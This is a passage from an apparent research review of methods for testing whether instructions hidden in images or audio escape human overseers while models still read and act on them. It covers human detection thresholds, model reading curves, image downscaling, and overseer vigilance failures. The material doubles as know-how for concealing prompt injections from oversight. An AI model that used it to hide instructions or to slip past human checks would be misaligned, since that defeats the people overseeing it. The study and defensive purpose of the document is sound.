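Dutta and Zhang's result could therefore have come from very cautious viewers at the usual threshold of visibility, or from viewers who saw nothing and occasionally guessed. The number of wrong choices would help to separate these explanations. Over 280 judgements, 4.2% is about 12 correct choices. If participants also picked the clean image about 12 times, they were probably guessing, but if they picked it only once, they saw something.

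The older method's 94.5% shows that participants were paying attention. Its obvious changes may also have made them more cautious, since a faint change can look clean by comparison. The study is reasonable evidence that people with relevant training wouldn't report these patches, even with the original next to them, but it doesn't show that they couldn't see them.

A three-way choice causes a similar problem in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered photographs of faces to stop image generators from imitating the people in them. At each of three caps, 26 volunteers each saw 30 pairs of an original and an altered photograph (780 judgements per cap). For each pair, they said which photograph was altered or that the two were the same. They were right 35% of the time at a cap of 4, 60.8%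 at 8 and 88.3% at 16.

The 35% can't establish that the changes were invisible. Xu and colleagues call it statistically identical to chance in a three-way choice and conclude that people couldn't tell the photographs apart, but the two photographs always differed, so the third answer was always wrong. A volunteer who picked one of the three answers at random would score 33%. One who saw no difference would score zero by saying so, or 50% by always guessing a side. The moderately cautious viewer in the table would score 35%, and so would many mixtures of these people. The 88.3% is much easier to interpret, since no way of guessing would produce it.

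### Access to the clean original

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, asked people a simpler question, whether two images were identical or different. They showed each of 80 photographs beside an identical copy, beside a version altered by a standard method, and beside a version with the changes concentrated in its busiest areas. Each of the 35 participants judged all 240 pairs. They saw each pair for five seconds and had unlimited time to answer.

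This design is more informative than the previous two because its identical pairs supply a false-alarm rate. Participants almost always recognised these pairs as identical. They also clicked "identical" much more often for changes in busy areas than for the standard changes, which supports the claim that busy areas hide changes better.

Whether people could see the better-concealed changes at all is a separate question. Göpfert and colleagues planned to test whether people call these pairs identical more than half the time, but 50% isn't the chance level in this task. Someone who sees a difference in 40% of the altered pairs will still call the other 60% identical. It is informative to compare these answers with those for pairs that really are identical, which they also planned to do. Calculating d′ from such data requires a different formula from the yes/no one, because each answer depends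 on comparing two images.

Showing people the original beside the manipulated picture makes a test harder for an attacker to pass, because the manipulation is the only difference between the two. If people can't find a change with the original there to compare, they almost certainly won't find it without one. But an overseer who receives only the manipulated picture might well miss a change that everyone saw in a side-by-side test.

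### Naming and transcribing

To test a claim that people cannot read an instruction, researchers can ask them what the item contains. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues distorted spoken commands so that a phone could still recognize them but people might not, then asked online listeners to write down what they heard. Listeners correctly transcribed the distorted "OK Google" about 22% of the time and "turn on airplane mode" about 24%, compared with 89% and 69% for the undistorted versions. But they got the distorted "call 911" right 94% of the time, perhaps because the phrase is familiar.

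People are very unlikely to guess a whole phrase correctly, so transcription scores are easier to interpret than most of those above. They don't measure detection, though, since listeners who made out no words could still hear a strange noise. The results also show why researchers should report each command separately, since an average across the three would hide the one that nearly everyone understood.

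*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes a protocol for a naming test with pictures so heavily altered that people may no longer recognise the object, although the model still does. Participants choose a category or answer "cannot tell", and nobody sees the same photograph at two levels of alteration, so they can't carry an answer over from an easier version. Unaltered pictures serve as attention checks, and the pass mark varies with the image collection because even attentive people can't name every unaltered picture that is only 32 pixels wide.

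Borji also alters some pictures with random noise of the same overall size as the manipulation. This control shows whether people fail because of the manipulation's particular pattern or because any change that large would make them fail. A second computer model, used in place of human viewers, correctly classified 49% of the manipulated pictures at one strength and only about 15% of those with matched noise. The human pilot had five participants, too few to make the same comparison. In a test of hidden instructions, matched noise could show whether people spot the manipulation or only notice that a picture looks grainy.

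### Why a non-significant result proves little

Many researchers test whether people can detect a manipulation better than chance and, if the result isn't significant, conclude that the manipulation is invisible. Fazlija and colleagues say this is wrong because absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that people can't tell the difference, and with too little data it can fail to reject that assumption even when it is false.

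Suppose a viewer makes 20 forced choices and gets 10 right, the average score for guessing. The viewer's true rate could still be near 70%, because someone with that rate would get 10 or fewer right about one time in twenty. With 20 trials, a viewer needs at least 15 correct answers for a significant result at the 5% level, and someone whose true rate is 60% will fall short seven times out of eight. A team that wants to call its manipulation invisible can therefore make that result more likely by running a smaller test.

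An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as a bound fixed in advance. The claim that people cannot tell succeeds only if the data contradict this assumption, so it fails when there is too little data. The usual method, called two one-sided tests, checks separately that the difference isn't too large in either direction.

### SCOOTER's six attacks

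Fazlija and colleagues built their SCOOTER framework around such a test. They invited 599 people from Prolific to six experiments, one for each attack, and kept complete results from 346. Participants had to read five colour-vision plates correctly and then find the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The second check used pictures altered in an ordinary photo editor, so participants learned what alterations can look like without learning the signs of any particular attack.

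In the main part, each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six attention checks were mixed in. Three were badly damaged pictures, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded. These exclusions favor neither a claim of visibility nor a claim of invisibility, because they remove people for not trying, not for how well they could see the alterations.

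To pass, an attack's average rating had to be within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. Fazlija and colleagues got this bound by drawing millions of random subsets of participants from their first three experiments and measuring how much the average rating of real photographs varied between subsets. The table gives the results, and its last column shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o also rated the altered photographs as modified.

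| Attack | Average for real photographs | Average for altered photographs | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29% |
| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61% |
| SemAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 89% |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 95% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap is more than five times the bound. A small study can fail this test for lack of data, so failure alone doesn't prove that people can see a change, but gaps this large are much stronger evidence that they can.

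The real photographs came from the same collection in every experiment, yet their average rating was 1.03 when participants saw them mixed with the most obvious alterations and 0.59 when mixed with the subtlest. Participants in the two experiments with the lowest averages also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Subtle alterations seem to have made people suspicious of all the images. Researchers therefore need to compare altered and clean items within the same session, since ratings from another study may reflect a different level of suspicion.

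The bound has two weaknesses. First, it reflects how much ratings fluctuate, not how much visibility an overseer could safely ignore. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, a gap of 0.2 would correspond to a d′ of about 0.17, or 55% correct in a forced choice, which matches the bound suggested earlier. With a different standard deviation, the same gap would correspond to a different d′. Second, an average can hide a few glaring failures. If one altered photograph in twenty scored three points lower than a real one and the rest scored the same as real ones, the gap would be only 0.15, and the attack could pass. Researchers can reduce both problems by using the same ratings to calculate the area under the curve described earlier, and by looking at each image separately.

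GPT-4o is useful as a first screen, but images that pass it still need to be tested on people. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and flagged most of the altered ones for four of the attacks, so researchers can fix the images it flags before paying people to rate them. However, it missed most of AdvPP's images, which people on average rated as modified. Fazlija and colleagues estimated that rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, compared with £215 (about $293) for a study with people. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check them against human ratings.

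The standard formulas for image quality did worse. Their combined score ranked Natural Color Fool best of the six, although people found it the easiest to spot. Even the formula that agreed best with people overall rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with their ratings.

### How many trials

For a two-way forced choice, a researcher can calculate the size of an equivalence test in advance. If b is the bound and people are really guessing, the number of independent trials needed for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level is roughly

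n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / (b − 0.5)²

The first number is the position on a bell curve that corresponds to 95%, and the second to 80%. The 0.25 is the variance of a guess between two options.

| Claim about the share correct | Trials needed if people are guessing |
|---|---|
| Below 60% | 155 |
| Below 55% | 620 |
| Below 52% | 3,900 |
| Below 51% | 15,500 |

With 620 trials and a bound of 55%, the claim passes if people get 320 or fewer right. It will often fail if people can detect the manipulation even very slightly. If their true rate is 52%, the claim passes only about 44% of the time, and the researcher would need about 1,700 trials to raise that chance to 80%.

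These figures cover only the upper bound. A viewer who consistently picks the clean image can also tell the two apart, but has misunderstood which is which. To rule this out as well, the researcher needs to show that the rate is between 45% and 55%, which takes about 860 trials.

A study that waits for people to mention an instruction needs a different calculation. If none of 30 people notices it, the true rate of noticing could still be as high as 9.5%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 30 would notice. To bring that limit below 1%, the researcher needs to test about 300 people and find that none of them notices.

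### How many people and images

The trial counts assume that answers are independent, which is rarely true when each person answers many questions. Suppose one person in ten sees a change perfectly and everyone else cannot see it at all. Average accuracy is then 55%, which is at the bound. A researcher who collects 620 trials from ten people has a 35% chance of recruiting nobody who can see the change, and the study will then probably pass.

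A common correction multiplies the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. In this example ρ is about 0.09. With 20 trials each, the multiplier is 2.7, so the researcher needs about 1,700 trials from 85 people. A sample that large will almost certainly include someone who can see the change. It is therefore better to test many people for a few trials each than a few people for hours.

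Judgements also cluster by image. A perturbation may be visible against every clear sky but not in any forest, so a thousand judgements of three photographs are little guide to a fourth. Xu and colleagues' 780 judgements per cap cover only 30 photographs of ten faces. Fazlija and colleagues drew on almost 3,000 real photographs and gave each participant a random selection. Before the equivalence test, they fitted a mixed-effects model, which can estimate the average effect and how much ratings vary between people and between images. Without such a model, researchers can overestimate how much independent evidence their ratings provide.

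Researchers should also look at individual scores, but a high score can be luck. If 85 people guess on 20 trials each, the best of them will typically get 15 or 16 right. Researchers can retest the highest scorers on new trials to see whether they were lucky or can tell the difference.

### Training and feedback

People get better at finding manipulations once they know what to look for. Göpfert and colleagues remark that after seeing a number of examples, people can quickly learn to recognise patterns typical of the network under attack. A test of untrained people may therefore underestimate how well an overseer can spot a manipulation they have seen before or read about in a security bulletin.

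Redgrave and Czajka showed participants two examples of the actual perturbations, while Fazlija and colleagues avoided examples from the attacks. This made their test easier for the attacks to pass, but the attacks still failed. To support a claim that something is hidden, it is safer to train participants on real examples and tell them after each practice trial whether they were right. Feedback also stops people from consistently choosing the wrong image. If participants still don't find the manipulation after this training, that is good evidence that they can't.

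### A recommended procedure

The following order suits a claim that people can't detect a manipulation.

1. Write down the claim before collecting data: who the observers are, the viewing conditions, the bound and the number of viewers the claim covers. Fix the number of participants, the number of trials and the reasons for excluding anyone, and publish the plan.

2. Compare the renderings, and stop there if they are identical. Otherwise calculate the contrast of the difference, and include in the test the zoom and brightness that should make it easiest to see.

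3. Draw the test items at random from everything the manipulation produces, and keep those that the model acts on. Hand-picked examples tend to flatter the method. Resize and compress the clean copies exactly like the altered ones, or people may detect the compression.

4. Screen the items with software or a vision model, and ask a few colleagues to look at them. If they spot the change easily, withdraw the claim or weaken it.

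5. Recruit people who match the stated observers and check their eyesight or hearing. Exclude those who fail attention checks, but never those who do unusually well. For a bound of 55%, about 85 people with 20 trials each is a sensible starting point.

6. Train participants with examples and feedback, using items that won't appear in the main test.

7. Show each altered item beside its clean copy, in random order, and make participants pick the altered one. Don't offer "neither" or "both look the same". Ask how confident they are after each choice, and show nobody the same base item twice.

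8. Mix in anchors, as the ITU method does, using slightly stronger manipulations. If participants miss these too, fix the test and start again.

9. Run the equivalence test with a model that allows for differences between people and between items. Publish the share correct and the upper end of its confidence interval even if the claim fails.

10. Retest the highest scorers, and the items that people found most often, with fresh trials. If one person or one kind of image stays well above chance, the claim has to exclude them explicitly or be dropped.

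For a claim about reading, participants in step 7 should transcribe the text or choose between two possible messages. For a claim about recognition, they should know what the user asked for and pick the document whose instruction didn't come from the user. The clean documents should then contain legitimate instructions. The forced choice, the anchors and the equivalence test work the same way for all three kinds of claim.

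## Measure what the model can read

A hidden instruction is one that the overseer can't read but the model acts on, and tests of people cover only the first half of that definition. A team could pass any such test by fading its text until the model couldn't read it either, but then the text wouldn't be an instruction to anyone. Investigators therefore need a psychometric function for the model as well.

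### A contrast test for models

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, treated eight open models like participants in a vision experiment:

1. They filtered random noise so that only detail of one fineness remained, up to 32 cycles per degree. A model has no distance from a screen, so they counted 64 pixels as one degree.
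2. They made each pattern at 160 contrasts, evenly spaced from 0 to 80%.
3. They showed the images to a model and asked a yes/no question such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" They used 25 wordings, some with another noun ("structure", "motif"), some with an added adjective ("visible", "discernible") and some with a different word order. Each wording got ten images per contrast and fineness.
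4. They fitted a Weibull curve to the share of yes answers, P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β), where c is the contrast, α sets the curve's position and β its steepness.
5. They took the contrast at which the curve reaches 50% as the threshold, which works out as α(ln 2)^(1/β). Sensitivity is its inverse, and they averaged it over the wordings.

No model matched the human contrast sensitivity function in both shape and level. Similarity in shape, measured by correlation with the human curve, ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. The two models with the best shape also had the largest error in level, probably because they were much less sensitive than people overall. Most models did worse than people on coarse patterns, but some did better on fine ones. If that holds for lettering, such a model could read strokes too fine for a person to read at 100% zoom.

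The test provides little evidence about contrasts below human thresholds, where a hidden instruction would have to be. Its contrasts rise in steps of about 0.5%, and people can already see some patterns at 0.5%. The faintest pattern in the test is therefore about as faint as a person can see, so a model that detects fainter patterns than people can would get similar results to one that only matches them.

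### Yes-rates have the same fault as in people

The fitted curve always starts at zero, as if a model never reported a pattern in a blank image. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues included images with zero contrast, so they could have counted these false alarms, but the curve's formula has no term for them.

A model's tendency to answer yes can greatly distort its measured threshold. Suppose two models are equally sensitive, and d′ grows in proportion to contrast. One answers yes to 2% of blank images and the other to 40%. The first reaches 50% yes answers when d′ is 2.05 and the second when d′ is 0.25, so the second would appear about eight times as sensitive.

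The wording of the question also affected the answers, most of all in the InternVL 2.5 models. LLaVA-1.5's answers varied less, but that doesn't show they were correct, since a model that always said yes wouldn't vary at all. Some of the wordings also differ in meaning. The word "noise" in "Is there a noise on the image?" describes these pictures exactly, but "Is there a composition on the image?" could confuse a person.

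Much of the dependence on wording may come from the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that when language models judge texts, attempts to bias their answers mainly move the criterion and leave sensitivity about the same. The paper treats the criterion as a property of the model and prompt together. If its finding also holds for images, d′ should vary less between wordings than the 50% point does.

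Researchers can calculate d′ for each wording from the yes-rates for patterned and blank images. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) does this for a question about whether two photographs show the same animal, and *GeoContext* (2026) does it for claims about where a photograph was taken. Researchers can also use a two-way forced choice, swapping the order of the images on half the trials in case the model favours one position.

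### Text that people read and models miss

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten people and six commercial models on 300 images. Each image had two overlapping texts, one in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. The table gives the share of texts transcribed exactly.

| Image size | Text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
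| 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded | 96.3% | 0% to 1% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

Telling the models about both layers barely helped. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Luna then usually returned a second text, while the other three mostly returned only one. Most of the second texts were unrelated to the shaded text, though sometimes a model got a few letters right and filled in the rest.

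Nobody can read the outlined text in the small images. The shaded text in the large images is hidden from the model but not from the overseer. If software shrinks a large image before the model receives it, the model can read the shaded text but not the outlined text, while an overseer with the original can read both. However, the participants had unlimited time and could sit as close as they liked, so a hurried overseer might notice only the sharp outlines.

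In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap after overlaying the halves of English words and cutting up and recombining the characters in Chinese idioms. Ten people read all of them, while the best model read about 20% of the English words and 5% of the Chinese idioms.

### Does shrinking the image help?

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduces HC-Bench, 112 generated scenes with a word or an object worked into their large-scale light and dark areas. When asked directly, 11 models recognised between 0% and 5.4% of the words and objects. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised recognition to between 91% and 100%.

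Later studies got much weaker results from shrinking. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the benchmark's text.

| Model | Original | One eighth of the size | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.4% | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4% | 33.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.8% | 28.6% | 25.0% |

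Image size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because one eighth of the original is roughly 64 to 180 pixels, close to the range Li and colleagues used. The scoring may matter more, because their procedure allowed them to name the hidden word and ask whether it was there when a model failed the direct question. If any of the high scores depend on such follow-ups, they include an unknown number of false alarms.

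Smaller models also gave mixed results. *ControlTrace* (2026) retested 84 of the images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that shrinking them helped, but less than Li and colleagues had reported. In *Now You See the Hate* (2026), shrinking the images lowered the score of an even smaller Qwen model from 17.0% to 2.7%. Showing it seven versions of each image raised the score to 98.2%, but a right answer on any one version counted.

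Li and colleagues write that people find the hidden content instinctively, but they didn't measure this, so the benchmark isn't good evidence of a gap between models and people. It does show that image size can affect what a model reads.

Peng and colleagues' own collection is better evidence of a gap between what people and models can read. It has 1,076 images from a content-moderation system, containing text that people can read directly or by squinting. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely a transcription matches the text, six people scored 98.6 and the four models in the table scored between 8.3 and 24.4. Shrinking the images to 40 × 40 pixels raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score to 66.9 but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 22.3 to 11.1.

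### Both curves on one axis

In the reverse case, some commercial models can read text that differs from its background by very few of an image's 256 levels, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*. Such text isn't necessarily hidden from people, because the earlier calculation put even a one-level difference above the human threshold for a short word at 400% zoom. An investigator has to test people and the model on the same files and compare the two curves.

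The horizontal axis should show the text's strength in the source file, such as its difference from the background in grey levels, because the screen and the model's software each change the image afterwards. The vertical axis should show the share of correct answers in the same task, such as choosing which of two messages an image contains.

Both curves also need the same analysis. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), which compares how well a model and people judge correlations in charts, refitted older human data because the original study had calculated its thresholds differently. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fits a separate curve to each of 19 people and 19 simulated observers. It reports bias and steepness separately, so that a preference for one answer isn't mistaken for sensitivity.

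In this example with invented numbers, the two curves are equally steep and the model needs half as much contrast as people do.

| Difference from background | People correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 grey levels | 50% | 54% |
| 3 grey levels | 52% | 65% |
| 4 grey levels | 54% | 82% |
| 5 grey levels | 59% | 94% |
| 8 grey levels | 82% | 100% |

Suppose the claim requires people to be right less than 55% of the time and the model at least 75%. The model reaches 75% at 3.6 grey levels and people reach 55% at 4.2, so both conditions hold only between those levels. The only whole number in that range is 4, even though the model is twice as sensitive as people. With curves this steep, the range exists only if the model's 75% threshold is below about 58% of the human one. If zooming in halves the human threshold, the range disappears.

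With real data, someone who claims that text is hidden should use the upper confidence limit of the human curve and the lower limit of the model's. A defender who wants to show that no such range exists should use the opposite limits and a threshold much lower than 75% for the model, because an attacker who sends a thousand emails may need the model to read only a few of them.

In some direct comparisons, the range that models can read and people can't is probably empty. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) gave 14 models photographs at eight levels of blur and compared their answers with those of four people who had named the objects in the same set of photographs. Blur lowered accuracy about as much in seven of the models as it did in people, and no model tolerated more blur than people did. People saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second, so an overseer with more time would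 probably do better. But the models and the people often failed on different photographs, so a model may still recognise one that a person can't.

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how strong a change must be before an observer notices it. On a scale up to 50, people noticed text embedded in a picture at a strength of 1.73, far lower than the 29.63 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The models tested are older, and noticing a change is a different task from reading a message.

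Investigators can't get the human curve by asking a model to pretend to be a person. When Chen described poor eyesight in the prompt but left the photographs sharp, none of the 14 models got worse at naming objects. At the most severe level, people were guessing, while the models were still right 84% to 98% of the time.

### Why the range has to be measured again

In November 2026, Vohra and Xu tested how large letters had to be for seven models to read them (*Know When to Zoom*, 2026). They printed five-character codes at ten sizes, in black on a white label, and put the label on plain grey images of four sizes. The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which a model read half the codes.

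| Model and setting | Image 1,024 pixels wide | Image 8,000 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, current size limit | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older size limit | 4.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, lowest resolution | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, highest resolution | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | image rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 15.1 |

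The readable size is nearly the same across models on the small image, but on the large one it depends heavily on the service and its settings. The human curve hardly changes, because an overseer can zoom in on a label in an image of any size. A range measured on a small image could therefore disappear on a large one.

Investigators can't calculate the whole shift in readable size from a service's resizing rule. Claude's current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one on the two largest images. The readable sizes differed by about that factor on the largest image, but only by a factor of about 1.55 on the second largest. The service that runs Qwen didn't shrink the three smaller images, yet Qwen's readable size still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels.

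How small text can be before models fail to read it also depends on the kind of picture. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) found that most of 20 commercial models read clean, computer-drawn letters down to about 5 pixels high, but began to fail at around 20 pixels in frames from phone videos. A letter on the 20/20 line of an eye chart would be about 5 pixels high on a screen with 64 pixels per degree, so on clean text these models roughly match a person with normal eyesight who doesn't zoom in.

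Agents can zoom in as well. When Vohra and Xu let Gemini 3.8 Flash choose a region and view it in the original image, its accuracy on questions about small objects rose from 68.1% to 83.0%. A curve measured with a single view of the whole image doesn't apply to an agent that can crop it.

Training can change how well a model reads the same image. Peng and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to read the squinting text, and its score on the original images rose from 26.5 to 88.6. Any claim about what a model can read should therefore include the model version, image size, service settings, available tools and wording of the request.

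### Reading and obeying

A model can read an instruction without following it, as both assistants did with the request for a signature in the altered algebra quiz. The share of attempts in which it acts on an instruction is roughly

P(acts) = P(reads) × P(acts after reading)

An attack can have a low success rate because the model rarely reads the instruction or because it reads it and declines. Suppose a model follows a faint instruction in 3% of attempts. To find out why, the investigator can repeat the test with the same sentence in plain black text. If the model follows that version in 4% of attempts, it probably reads the faint one about three times in four and usually declines. If it follows the plain version in 60%, it probably reads the faint one only about one time in twenty. These estimates assume that faintness doesn't affect the model's willingness to obey, which may be wrong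 if the model treats faint text as suspicious or as part of the background.

Signal detection theory can also describe the decision to act. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), acting when a model should is a hit, and acting when it shouldn't is a false alarm. In prompt injection, a model that follows planted instructions as often as the user's has a d′ of zero, even if it ignores both. A developer could lower the attack success rate just by making the model more reluctant to act, without making it better at telling the two kinds of instruction apart. Testers should therefore also report how often the model follows legitimate instructions.

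A model that can't transcribe a text may still be affected by it. Peng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a model's image encoder. The classifiers scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detecting whether a picture contained hidden text, but at most 0.72 at identifying individual Chinese characters, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The encoder's output contained evidence of the text even though the model usually couldn't read it. Adversarial perturbations contain no words to transcribe. Investigators should therefore compare what the model does with the altered file and with the clean copy, as well as asking it what it can read.

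## Allow for how overseers work in practice

A laboratory threshold describes people performing close to their best. Participants in a forced-choice test are fresh, look straight at the pictures, and know that one of the two pictures in every trial contains a manipulation. Someone who checks what an AI agent reads may go weeks without meeting a manipulation, and usually has other work to do at the same time. Overseers have some advantages, such as being able to zoom in or ask colleagues, but most of the differences make a manipulation easier to miss.

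### Rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

People may do even worse with rarer targets. Players of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The figures come from *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which draws on millions of searches. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which could explain part of the gap, but most overseers also have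 little practice with hidden instructions.

Experts miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms that the 14 radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the 14 radiologists had missed 30% of them in the clinic. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so experts could see those seven when cancer was common.

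False alarms were also less common in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Putting both pairs of rates into the earlier formulas gives a criterion c of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, while d′ falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cancers, that fall in d′ could be due to chance. The clinic differed from the laboratory in other ways besides how rare cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, but the clinic may also have had more interruptions.

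*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while d′ did not change significantly. It found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that the average is too high.

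If rarity mainly moves the criterion, a d′ from the laboratory should carry over to the office better than a hit rate does. The criterion moved more in experiments where people learned after each search whether they had been right. Most overseers never learn what they missed, so their criterion may move less than it did in those experiments.

Some misses may be closer to accidentally pressing the wrong button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "absent" can get into the habit of giving that answer too quickly. An overseer who has clicked "approve" all morning could also start clicking it too quickly.

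### Attention that drifts

People also get worse at noticing signals the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report each double jump it made. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such vigilance tasks are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Mackworth's result is therefore a better guide to watching an agent click through web pages than to reading a document.

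But people can look at a page without thinking about it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

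Mind-wandering differs from a shift in criterion because people whose minds wander take in less of the page and so have less to report. Both explanations could be right in different settings. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and the criterion shift is smaller without feedback. But their evidence relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and targets appeared in one of every ten searches, far more often than most overseers will encounter them.

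People also look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets get rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. An overseer who never looks directly at an instruction can notice it only in peripheral vision, where contrast thresholds are much higher.

### Things nobody is looking for

The participants in these experiments at least knew what they were searching for. People whose attention is on another task can fail to notice something in plain view, an effect called inattentional blindness. In a well-known demonstration, about 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for signs of disease missed a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. Expertise doesn't necessarily help. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than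 novices to miss it when it was large. They suggest that experts are better at filtering out details irrelevant to the comparison.

The closest parallel to a legible prompt injection comes from written medical reports. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four radiology reports to interpret, with three minutes for each. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 46 physicians, it was a plausible sentence from an eye examination, recording that the patient's pupils were normal, and for the other 44 it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. Only 10 physicians (22%) noted the plausible sentence, compared with 33 (75%) who noted the *Doctor Who* line.

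Anyone could have read either sentence. In pilot testing by Kates and colleagues, people told to look for the added text found it readily. The physicians' task was to describe abnormalities in the reports, so some may have noticed the sentence without writing it down. Of the 43 who marked or mentioned it, only one said they would contact the radiology department. An organisation that relies on staff to stop an attack therefore needs to know how many would act on what they notice.

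The gap between the two sentences also matters for choosing test items. A planted instruction that sounds like the rest of the document is probably much easier to overlook than an absurd one, so a test with only conspicuous instructions would overstate how well overseers detect planted instructions. The README readers described earlier fit this pattern, since none of them called a planted instruction suspicious.

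### Camouflaged words, with and without a warning

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) appears to show how much a warning helps. The researchers generated more than 4,500 social-media posts, each pairing a text with a picture that contained a camouflaged word. Reading the word together with the rest of the post made the post harmful. Some words were made of objects such as seashells, some were formed by the layout of the scene, and others were made by darkening parts of the picture.

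In the first test, 114 people judged whether six posts, two of each type, contained harmful information. They did not know that pictures might contain camouflaged words. Ninety-seven used phones and 17 used desktop computers. In the second test, four people who knew to look for camouflaged words each inspected 300 posts, 100 of each type.

| Type of camouflage | Unwarned, on phones: judged the post correctly | Unwarned, on desktops: judged the post correctly | Warned: read the word |
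|---|---|---|---|
| Objects forming letters | 70% | 68% | 97% |
| Scene suggesting letters | 71% | 64% | 96% |
| Darkened areas | 89% | 68% | 98% |

Participants answered different questions in the two tests, so the difference between the scores (64% to 89% without a warning, 96% to 98% with one) does not show how much the warning improved detection. An unwarned participant could call a post harmful because the visible part of the sentence sounded sinister, without seeing the word. Another could read the word and consider the post harmless. The first test also has no false-alarm rate, because all six of its posts were harmful.

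The samples are also small, with only six posts in the first test and four readers in the second. The difference between phones and desktops deserves little weight. Some answers are probably missing, because seventeen people judging two posts of each type would make 34 judgements, and no whole number out of 34 gives the exact desktop percentages in the paper.

Finally, Li and colleagues designed the pictures for people to read. They used large, bold letters, printed an incomplete sentence at the top or bottom to draw viewers towards the missing word, and checked by hand that the hidden text was legible. Someone hiding an instruction from an overseer would want the overseer to miss it, so neither column of results predicts how often overseers would notice one.

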